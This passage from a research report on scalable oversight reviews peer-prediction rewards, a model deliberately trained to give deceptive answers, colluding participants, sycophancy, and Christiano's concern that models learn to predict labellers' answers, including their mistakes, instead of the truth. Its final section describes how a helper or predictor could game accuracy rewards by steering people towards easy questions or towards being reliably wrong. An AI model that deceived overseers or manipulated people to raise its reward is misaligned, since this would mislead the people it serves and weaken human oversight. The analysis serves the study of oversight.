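where the expert supplies both probabilities. If the expert gives Bob's actual answer a 40% chance beforehand and 60% after reading Alice's, she scores log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If her answer misleads the expert and the probability drops to 20%, she scores −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants.

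The method's guarantee assumes that participants and experts share a prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. In that case honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The guarantee also requires a real connection between what Alice knows and what Bob reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that without it, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. It adds that in the original 2005 method, equilibria with uninformative reports can be rewarded as highly as honesty.

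People and models don't share all their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool can make up for this. For example, with four possible answers and fairly modest disagreement (each of the two constants that measure variation in beliefs set to 1), roughly 1,500 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure with 95% probability that lying gains a participant at most 0.1. Fewer may be enough, but their training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so the proof doesn't support its results.

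In that experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores, on questions from 85 subjects and without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Having a 7-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly worked less well. But peer prediction barely changed models that nobody had trained to deceive. The method restored answers that the model could already give before the deceptive training, and there is little sign that it taught the model anything new.

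The most useful test of a training signal is whether the score distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between score and correctness for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
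| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct judging with small scoring models and worse with large ones. The paper's explanation is that a small model can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does it a lot of harm. The paper also notes that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low, which explains the small correlations but not the negative ones.

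The scores look better when averaged by subject. Their correlation with accuracy was then 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere. It was close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. But training compares different answers to the same question, and a score that ranks subjects well can still rank those answers badly.

Collusion is a further weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, a participant who switched from lying to honesty generally gained, even when most of the others were lying. Another problem is that participants get no reward for reporting something only they know if it has no bearing on anyone else's answer. This is serious for scalable oversight, because the knowledge developers most want from a superhuman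 system is knowledge nobody else has. Qiu and colleagues suggest larger and more varied groups as a remedy for both problems, but admit in their slides that this is closer to a rule of thumb than a solution.

A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of a group answer four to the circle question, but everyone predicted that only 20% would. Each of them scores log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. The other 60% answer three, which the group predicted 80% would do, so they each score log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. The correct answer, four, therefore scores higher even though most of the group chose three. Each person also gets a separate score for how accurately they predicted the group's answers.

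Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this as a training reward, with many responses from one model as the group. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from a user from 23% to 4%. It also raised the model's accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, about as high as training on the correct answers did. But the method assumes that the responses are samples of what the model believes, and the researchers state that this belief need not be correct. The method therefore suits sycophancy, where the model often knows the answer but doesn't give it, better than it suits questions where the model's belief is wrong.

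This approach depends on participants making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. On the 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that are individually accurate and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A group of the best available models may therefore be a poor source of independent opinions.

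*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested simple voting among models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. The conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, explains that models often agree because they share mistakes. Peer prediction doesn't reward agreement as such, so it may do better than a vote, but it still can't detect an error that every participant makes and expects the others to make.

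Some theoretical results limit how few questions a score can be based on. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) considers rewards that are computed from two participants' reports alone and that average out to a measure of the information the reports share. If both participants have answered only three or fewer of the same questions, the only such reward is always zero. Four shared questions are enough for a nonzero reward, and a scheme that varies the number at random can use fewer than three on average. Qiu and colleagues can score a single question because their expert's probabilities bring in outside knowledge.

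Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, removes the second participant. He starts from the fact that agreement between two noisy answers understates how much information each one carries about the task. If a task has one of two equally likely values and each answer gets it wrong 10% of the time, one answer carries 0.53 bits, but two answers share only 0.32 bits. His method runs the same model repeatedly, on the same task and on new ones, and counts how many runs it takes for an earlier answer to come up again. If it comes up sooner on the same task, the answer must depend on the task. The average score equals the information about the task that the answers keep. But a model that reversed every yes and no would keep just as much information, and a model that copied out the question would keep all of it. The score can penalise a model for withholding or scrambling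 what it would otherwise report, but it can't replace an answer key.

To use peer prediction on people, a developer would reward the helper when Ana's answer helps predict other people's answers. The developer would have to keep the helper away from those people. Otherwise, it could give everyone the same false belief, and their answers would predict one another very well.

### Learning to predict the key

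Paul Christiano described how a model can learn the wrong behavior even from good training answers. In his example, a model watches video and answers questions about what happens next, and its training data are answers written by people. The model could learn to work out what happened and report it, or it could learn to predict what the people would write. As long as those people are right, both methods give identical answers, so training does not distinguish between them.

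When people are wrong, predicting what they would say differs from reporting what is true. Suppose an intruder enters a data centre and edits the surveillance records. A person who looked at the records would say that nobody came in. A model that predicts people's answers would give the same answer, even if it had inferred what really happened.

Christiano gives two reasons why training may produce the predictor of people rather than an honest model. First, the predictor may be simpler. A model of the world already includes the people in it, so training only has to find the part that predicts what they would write. An honest model also needs a way to translate its whole model of the world into ordinary language. In his illustration, specifying that translation takes 10,000 bits, while finding the part that predicts people takes 1,000. Second, the predictor fits the data better because it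 reproduces the labellers' mistakes, and with enough data even a small advantage in fit determines which model training produces.

Christiano suggested adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a more careful process, perhaps with AI assistance, gets right. A model that had learned to predict the ordinary labellers would fail on those questions, but it could still learn to predict the careful process, which in his illustration takes 2,000 bits, far fewer than honesty does. He therefore proposed training one model to give both the true answer and the answer people would write, and requiring the two to agree on questions that people get right. Knowing how to use language correctly would then also determine much of how people answer, and he hoped this would save enough bits to offset the extra ones that honesty needs. He presented all this as work in progress and doubted that the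 details would hold up. One reader objected that there is no independent standard for a "real" answer, since people decide what counts as one. Christiano replied that he had no precise general definition either, but that giving a real answer is clearly different from saying what a person would say, because people can be deceived.

Rewarding Ana's accuracy has the same problem. If experts write the answer key, a(q, h) is the chance that Ana agrees with them, and the best help leads her to whatever they would say. A performance predictor trained on these marks also learns to predict agreement with the experts, including where they are wrong. The best protection is to ask about events that resolve later, such as the bank's decision, because the outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The key is then only as reliable as the record of what happened, and an intruder who can edit that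 record can also change the key.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Even if these problems are solved and people answer more accurately with a system's help, that may not show that the oversight is working. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol (a procedure for overseeing a system) called OpenTrust, in which the system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. Given that choice on a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore have been over 90% accurate with no oversight at all, and would have had no protection if the system had started to lie.

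They propose to measure how much better a system does by telling the truth. They run each protocol twice, with the system arguing for the true answer and then for the false one, and record how far the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the case for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the difference is zero.

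Accuracy can rank the two protocols in the opposite order. If the system tells the truth 90% of the time, the judge under OpenTrust is right in 90% of cases, while the more sceptical judge assigns the truth an average probability of only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. But only the sceptical judge gives a system whose goal is to be believed an incentive to be honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models arguing the cases also had a calculator. The scores use squared error instead of logarithms, so each score is twice the gap between the two probabilities, up to a maximum of 2.

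| What the judge sees | Advantage of telling the truth |
|---|---|
| A debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Nothing but the question | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| One side, with follow-up questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the system the most reason to be honest, but not by much over a judge with no help. Having the judge hear one argument, the experiments' stand-in for RLHF, gave the system no more reason to be honest than scoring it on whether it agreed with the judge's own opinion. Letting the judge question a single adviser did far worse, apparently because the adviser could persuade the judge. The experiments were small, used one judge model, and relied on models that the researchers had told to lie. The measure also averages over questions, so it could miss a rare but disastrous lie.

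The criticism applies differently to a system trained on people's accuracy, which would be rewarded for people being right rather than for being believed. If Ana believes everything the helper says and the answer key is right, a truthful helper earns full reward and a lying one earns nothing, so her trust does not weaken the incentive to be truthful. Her trust becomes a problem on questions without a key, where no reward distinguishes true answers from false ones and Ana has only her own judgement to rely on. Developers could test whether people notice being misled by adapting the benchmark so that the helper informs some people and misleads others on questions with known answers.

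## How accurately can human performance be predicted?

A performance predictor can replace real tests only if its forecasts are close to how people actually do. Results so far are modest. Researchers can forecast people's answers better than by guessing 50% every time, mainly by looking at how other people answered the same question. Forecasts of whether a person will be right have usually been too inaccurate for a developer to use in deciding when to trust the person over an AI. These studies are direct evidence of how predictable people are, but they apply to training only by analogy because none of them used the forecasts as a reward.

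### Forecasting considered judgments from quick ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to predict slow judgments, the ones people reach after careful thought or research. To avoid paying for many of these, the researchers aimed to collect mostly quick guesses, which are much cheaper, and learn how they relate to slow judgments.

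More than 800 volunteers gave over 25,000 judgments of how likely a statement was to be true. Some statements were estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had already judged. For each puzzle, volunteers answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over the next minute and again over three more minutes. For the political claims, they had more time and could use a search engine.

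Algorithms then had to predict slow judgments that the team had held back. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and actual judgments, so lower is better.

| What the forecast assumes or uses | Puzzles | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Everyone is certain of the correct answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The correct answer, plus how people answer on average when a statement is true or false | 0.111 | 0.112 |
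| Other people's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The same, with 97% of slow judgments removed from the training data | 0.114 | 0.127 |

Predictions based on other people's answers had 29% less error on the puzzles and 10% less on the political claims than always predicting 50%. On the puzzles, the typical miss fell from about 37 percentage points to 31. Assuming that everyone knew the answer did worse than predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong.

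The last row supports the original idea. With almost all the slow judgments removed, the method still kept 60% of its improvement on the puzzles and about 70% on the political claims. But Evans and colleagues describe their dataset as seriously flawed. Slow judgments were only a little more accurate than quick ones, which makes quick ones look like better substitutes than they might be on harder tasks. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and differences in skill among the best two-thirds of participants could have been noise. We therefore can't tell from this data whether Ana's accuracy is predictable, as opposed to the average person's.

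The questions did differ in difficulty, from some that nearly everyone got confidently right to others where people leaned towards the wrong answer. With fewer than 2,500 training questions of each type, the algorithms could not learn to recognise the hard ones from their wording. This is a serious limitation for a training signal, which has to score questions that nobody has answered yet. It is also the result most likely to be out of date, because current language models understand questions far better and can often work out the correct answer, which the table suggests would help.

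Ought ran the study with Evans, and its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, says the work was meant to serve AI safety. Ought wanted to train fast models to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help, a step called distillation. The early version of that step would resemble predicting slow judgments. Ought has since discontinued the web app that collected the data.

### Forecasts of other things

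Centaur, a 2025 language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, predicts which option a participant will choose rather than whether the choice will be correct. When a question has a known correct answer, predicting the choice also predicts accuracy. But many psychology experiments ask people to choose between options with no correct answer, such as two gambles, so success at imitating participants doesn't establish that a model can tell which hard questions people will get wrong.

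Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, predict when language models, rather than humans, will be reliable judges. Their system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, has ten models that can score a summary or an answer based on retrieved documents. For each judge and each quality to be scored, such as completeness, a separate classifier estimates the chance that the judge's score will be close to a human expert's, using features of the text including its length, readability and topic. The system then picks the judges with the highest estimates and averages their scores, weighting each score in proportion to the judge's estimate.

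Li and colleagues report that this matches experts' rankings significantly better than any single judge or a fixed panel. A developer could try the same method on people, using their past answers and an answer key. People would be harder to predict, though, because they learn and get tired, while a fixed model can score thousands of texts without doing either. The raters in the DeepMind study, for example, became more accurate with practice.

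### Choosing between the person and the AI

The most practical use of such forecasts is routing, which means deciding for each item whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Suppose that on item x the person is right with probability h(x) and the AI with probability m(x). A router makes the fewest errors by choosing the person whenever

h(x) > m(x)

If using the person's time is as bad as a fraction c of an error, the router should choose the person only when h(x) − m(x) is greater than c.

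Many routers pass an item to a person whenever the AI's confidence is low, even if the person would do worse than the AI. Research on learning to defer tries to avoid this mistake by training the router on examples that include people's answers as well as the correct ones. Some versions train the AI together with the router, so that the AI can concentrate on the items people get wrong.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ana and an AI each check 1,000 statements about the central bank.

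| Kind of statement (invented figures) | Number | AI right | Ana right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 600 | 95% | 80% |
| Officials' remarks, correctly reported in the press | 300 | 70% | 90% |
| Officials' remarks, misreported in the press | 100 | 50% | 10% |

The AI alone gets 83% right and Ana alone gets 76%. A router that could recognise all three kinds would use Ana only for the correctly reported remarks and get 570 + 270 + 50 = 890 right, or 89%. So a person who is less accurate overall can still improve the result, as long as the router can identify the cases where she is more accurate.

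Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall disadvantage disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23.

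Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a large test of routing on oversight tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included checking facts, spotting deception by AI systems and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The majority answer of three raters counted as the human answer. Raters without help were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes:

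| Who was right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

A perfect router would therefore be right 78% of the time, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Pairing Sonnet with Gemini instead of people would help less, because the two models' errors are more correlated (0.60, against 0.41 between people and a model). These figures probably overstate the gain from routing on ordinary tasks, since the researchers deliberately chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes.

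The real routers gained almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried three rules. The first chose the answer with the higher confidence, after correcting for over- or underconfidence. The second used the person's answer whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. The third used two statistical models to predict whether the person was right and whether the AI was, so it included a simple predictor of human performance. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source. This comparison is biased in favour of routing, because the researchers picked the best rule using the test results.

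The routers failed because the available signals separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Sonnet's stated confidence reached 73% and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the three raters, the signal used for people, reached only 64%. The forecasts that used both sides' confidence did not consistently beat the rule of taking the more confident answer.

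Access to a model's internal workings didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to read a smaller open model's internal state as it processed a question and predict whether the person or the AI would be the better choice. This task is similar to predicting how hard a question is for people. The gains varied by dataset, and no method consistently beat using the better of the two alone.

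Jain and colleagues at DeepMind had more success. Routing by the AI's confidence gained 1.6 points over the AI alone. They worked on a single fact-checking task, while Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to several datasets at once. This could explain part of the difference, because a threshold that suits fact-checking may be wrong for detecting deception.

### Why good average forecasts can miss rare errors

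A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If people answer 62.5% of all questions correctly, a predictor that gives 62.5% for every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing.

This can hide a serious problem, as Ana's statements show. Suppose the router can identify officials' remarks but not which ones the press misreported. Ana is right on 280 of the 400 remarks (70%), and the AI is right on 260 (65%). A predictor that gives Ana a 70% chance of being right on each remark is calibrated, and the router sends her all 400. Overall accuracy rises to 85%, better than either of them alone. But on the 100 misreported remarks, accuracy falls from the AI's 50% to Ana's 10%. Her errors are systematic because she believed the newspapers, and the router now sends her the remarks she is most likely to get wrong.

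Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the models' confidence scores reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all the data combined, but the gap within individual datasets stayed at 14 to 18 percentage points. Overconfidence on one kind of task can cancel out underconfidence on another, making the combined gap smaller than the gaps on individual tasks. These scores were for the AI's answers, but averaging could hide errors in forecasts of people's accuracy in the same way.

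More testing may not reveal the rare errors quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a predictor gives people a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and that this is right except on 1% of questions, where their real chance is 10%. People's overall accuracy is then 89.2%, 0.8 points below the forecast. A developer who tested people on randomly chosen questions would need about 6,000 answers for that difference to equal two standard errors, and would still not know which questions caused it. These questions matter even if they start out rare, because training a system against the predictor could make them more common.

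### How AI help changes the forecast

A performance predictor for scalable oversight has to forecast how well people do with help, which can differ greatly from how well they do alone. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about DeepMind's research on assisting raters, Bridgers (2024) recommends splitting results by whether the AI was right. If people do worse with help than alone on items the AI got wrong, they trust it too much. If they score well below 100% with help on items it got right, they trust it too little. An average over all items can hide both problems.

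Shi and colleagues made this split for two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without indicating a preference. In the second, Gemini broke the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
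|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task in parts (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

If a developer fitted a predictor to unassisted people and used it for people shown candidate answers, its forecast of overall accuracy would be off by less than one point. But on the items where the AI was wrong, which are where an overseer is most needed, the forecast would be nearly twice the real accuracy.

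The effect of help also varied widely between tasks. Showing candidate answers and splitting the task into parts each raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. When raters judged detailed but unsafe plans, they were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the task split into parts.

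The help may have failed because people did little of the work themselves. On a lie-detection task, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. On questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. However, the researchers treat the differences between conditions as observational, so the help may not have caused all of them. On some of the factual questions, the assistants also could not search the web, although the versions of the models used for comparison could.

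Shi and colleagues suggest either asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the AI's verdict. The second idea follows the DeepMind study, in which people judged better when to trust the AI if they saw evidence alone than if they also saw a verdict. A developer would need to measure people's performance again after either change, because a predictor fitted to one form of help may not work for another.

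### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues suggest that one reason people fail to catch an AI's errors may be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who expects an AI to be right may start by believing its answer and then find reasons to keep believing it.

In their first experiment, people's accuracy rose to 71% but stayed below the model's 75%. The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did improve accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

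The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Looking for contradictions would fail against a model that tells a consistent falsehood.

People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave their own estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the freelancers also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

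| Group | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

The research questions did not help, and in the first wave of participants they were associated with slightly lower accuracy. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus.

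Either confirmation bias or misleading search results would explain this. To distinguish between them, the experiment would have needed a large, randomly assigned group that researched the same questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The ten people who worked without AI were not randomly assigned. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost everyone.

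If every answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, scores over 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Scores in the group that saw only GPT-4's answers had a spread of 4 points, which suggests that people in that group tended to miss the same questions. A performance predictor could do well on such people just by forecasting that they will score about as well as the AI, because they add so little of their own judgment.

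### Would the results hold for a stronger model?

The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggested that people in the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. If so, and if they never overruled the model wrongly, their accuracy with help is

model's accuracy + share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong

On the exam questions in that study, people using the model scored 9 percentage points higher than the model alone. This strategy would explain the whole difference if people knew the answers to 9% of the questions and the model got those same questions wrong. They wouldn't need any skill at detecting bad arguments. That percentage shrinks as models improve, so people add less to the model's accuracy.

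The evidence for this strategy is indirect. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer. A replication found a bigger difference, 3.6 compared with 5.8. This is consistent with people accepting quick answers on easy questions, but hard questions would probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people used. On the reading-comprehension questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so the explanation may not apply to that task.

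In the version of their study published at the 2026 AAAI conference, Recchia and colleagues state that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Still, a predictor fitted to people working with today's model would have learned how often they correct that model's mistakes. A stronger model will make different mistakes, and people will be able to recognise fewer of them.

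### Modelling what people believe

A developer who knows that a person is likely to be wrong still has to decide what to do with that person's feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose predicting what people think the AI has done. If a rater misunderstood what the AI did and the developer knows this, the developer can treat the rating as a judgment of what the rater thought it did.

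The main example comes from a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but raters thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. Ordinary training would then reward holding the hand in front of the ball. If the developer knew what the raters believed, the same feedback would count in favour of grasping.

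In the mathematical version, a person's value for a piece of behaviour is a sum over its features:

value = Σ (how strongly the feature is present) × (how much the person likes it)

The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses how strongly they believe each feature is present. The developer knows the feedback, assumes the beliefs are known too, and solves for how much the person likes each feature.

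Suppose there are two features, the hand being near the ball, with unknown value n, and the ball being grasped, with unknown value g. A rater gives a score of 1 to a video in which she wrongly believes that the hand has grasped the ball. She believes that both features are present, so

n + g = 1

Taking the video at face value would give n = 1, since the hand was only near the ball. The belief model avoids that mistake but doesn't yet determine which feature she liked. If she then sees a video from the side, notices that the hand is near the ball without touching it, and scores it 0, then n = 0 and therefore g = 1. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the available feedback is enough to answer every such question. They prove that this happens if the person's beliefs about what they observe, in combination, cover all the mixtures of features that can occur.

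A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features a person thinks in terms of. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can work as well, if a linear formula can translate it into the person's own features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest that large pretrained models could supply such a set, since researchers have used simple linear methods to extract recognisable human concepts from the internal states of language models. The work is theoretical, and they did not test the proposal on people.

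A belief model has to do more than a performance predictor, which only has to estimate that Ana has, say, a 30% chance of being right about the interest rate. The belief model has to identify her mistake, for example that she thinks a remark about next month's meeting was about this one. That would be much more useful to a helper, which could then explain the point she misunderstood. But if the belief model is wrong about what a rater saw, it will attribute her feedback to the wrong behaviour. In the robot example, a model that wrongly treated the rater as having noticed the gap between the hand and the ball would infer that she likes hands that stop short.

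## Why would a model steer towards questions that people find easy?

In July 2020, a reader of the LessWrong post about splitting debate between two systems liked the idea of an epistemic helper but worried that rewarding one for people's predictions would let it gain by manipulating which predictions people make and how those predictions turn out. The reader thought helpers and oracles were generally dangerous if they were agents. An agent here is a system that plans ahead and chooses actions for their predicted consequences, or one whose training objective depends on the consequences of its actions.

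The post's author agreed that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to steer the world towards states in which people ask easy questions. But the author thought that the danger depends on how powerful the system is, and that a weaker system could often improve people's predictions more easily than it could make the world more predictable. In another comment, a reader called skill at prediction the best reward on the post's list.

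The thread contains no numbers, but simple arithmetic shows how large the incentive could be under any reward based on average accuracy. The theorems about forecasts that influence outcomes apply directly to a performance predictor, but only by analogy to a helper. None of this shows that training would produce a system that steers, which experiments would have to test.

### Two ways to raise average accuracy

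Let N(q) be the natural distribution, meaning how often each question q would come up if the helper had no influence on the choice. Let I(q) be the induced distribution, meaning how often it comes up once the helper has had its influence. With a(q, 0) again standing for a person's accuracy alone and a(q, h) for their accuracy with help, the total change in average accuracy is

Σ N(q) · [a(q, h) − a(q, 0)] + Σ [I(q) − N(q)] · a(q, h)

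The first sum is the gain on the questions people would have asked anyway. The second is the effect of the change in the mix of questions, and it is positive when the mix shifts towards questions that people answer well. Average accuracy combines the two, so a developer who tracks only the average can't tell them apart.

Suppose people ask 60 hard questions, on which they are right half the time, and 40 easy ones, on which they are right 90% of the time. One helper teaches them enough to reach 60% on the hard questions. Another teaches them nothing, but gets them to ask 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones.

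| What the helper does | Hard questions | Easy questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 at 50% | 40 at 90% | 66% |
| Teaches | 60 at 60% | 40 at 90% | 72% |
| Changes the mix | 10 at 50% | 90 at 90% | 86% |
| Both | 10 at 60% | 90 at 90% | 87% |

The helper that teaches nothing gains 20 points, while the one that teaches gains 6. To gain 20 points by teaching alone, a helper would have to raise people's accuracy on the hard questions from 50% to 83%. Steering can match the teacher's 6-point gain by moving just 15 of the 100 questions from hard to easy.

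Steering also reduces the reward for teaching, and the more a system steers, the less it gains by teaching. With the original mix of questions, the lesson on hard questions adds 6 points. Once 90% of the questions are easy, it adds only 1, because few people are asking the questions it helps with.

The average can rise while people get worse at both hard and easy questions. If bad help lowers accuracy to 45% on hard questions and 85% on easy ones, but 90% of the questions are now easy, the average is 81%. That is 15 points above where it started and 9 points above the good teacher's result. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

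A helper could steer people towards easier questions in small ways. After answering Ana's question about Thursday's interest-rate decision, it could suggest that she look next at what the bank did last month. It could treat an ambiguous question as the easier of its two meanings, or answer hard questions so tediously that people who have them go elsewhere. Changing how predictions turn out, the reader's other worry, would take more influence. If thousands of traders used the same helper and it told them all to expect a rate rise, markets would move as though the bank had already decided to raise rates, and the bank might then be reluctant to surprise them. Ana's forecast would be more accurate, but she wouldn't understand the economy any better.

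A shift towards easier questions isn't always a bad sign, though. A good teacher often breaks a hard problem into steps that a student can manage, and a record of the lesson would also show many easy questions and few hard ones. The easy questions need to lead back to the hard one, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether they do.

### Rewarding uplift instead

In this example, rewarding uplift removes the gain from steering people towards easy questions. People get 90% of those questions right with or without help, so steering earns nothing, while the teacher still earns 6 points.

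But uplift also depends on the mix of questions. It is largest on questions that people almost never get right alone and almost always get right once told the answer. Ana is unlikely to know what the central bank's interest rate was in some month forty years ago. If she has a 10% chance of getting it right alone and a 95% chance after the helper tells her, the uplift is 85 percentage points.

| Kind of question | Alone | With help | Uplift | Share of mistakes removed |
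|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 20% |
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0% |
| Trivia | 10% | 95% | 85 points | 94% |

If the teaching helper persuades people to swap 10 of their 60 hard questions for trivia, average uplift rises from 6 points to 13.5. To get the same uplift with the original questions, it would have to raise people's accuracy on the hard ones to 72.5%. Trivia also scores far higher when the reward is the share of mistakes removed, which might seem a fairer measure for questions with less room to improve. Trivia scores higher even when the reward is plain accuracy, because people reach 95% on trivia and 90% on easy questions.

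Uplift gives a helper the same credit for supplying a fact that nobody wanted as for supplying one that a person needed and asked for. It would also reward confusing wording. If people alone get a plainly worded question right 80% of the time and a version full of double negatives 55% of the time, and the helper can get them to 90% on either, its uplift is 10 points on the plain version and 35 on the confusing one.

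Rewarding accuracy favours questions that people answer well with help, whether or not the help made a difference, while rewarding uplift favours questions where a little help makes a big difference. Switching from one reward to the other therefore changes which questions are worth steering towards, but doesn't remove the incentive to steer.

### The predictor's own incentive

Like the helper, the performance predictor could have an incentive to steer. It is normally rewarded for forecasting accurately, and a change in the people it forecasts could increase that reward.

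Suppose the developer scores the predictor by squared error, also called the Brier score. If Ana has a probability p of answering correctly, even an honest forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p). This loss is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when p is either 0.95 or 0.05. A predictor that could influence Ana would therefore gain as much by making her reliably wrong as by making her reliably right.

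To be right only 5% of the time on yes-or-no questions, Ana would need to believe something false, because someone who knows nothing and guesses is right about half the time. In the earlier example with misreported remarks by officials, she trusted the newspapers and was right 10% of the time. Her answers to those questions are very easy to forecast, with an expected loss of only 0.09.

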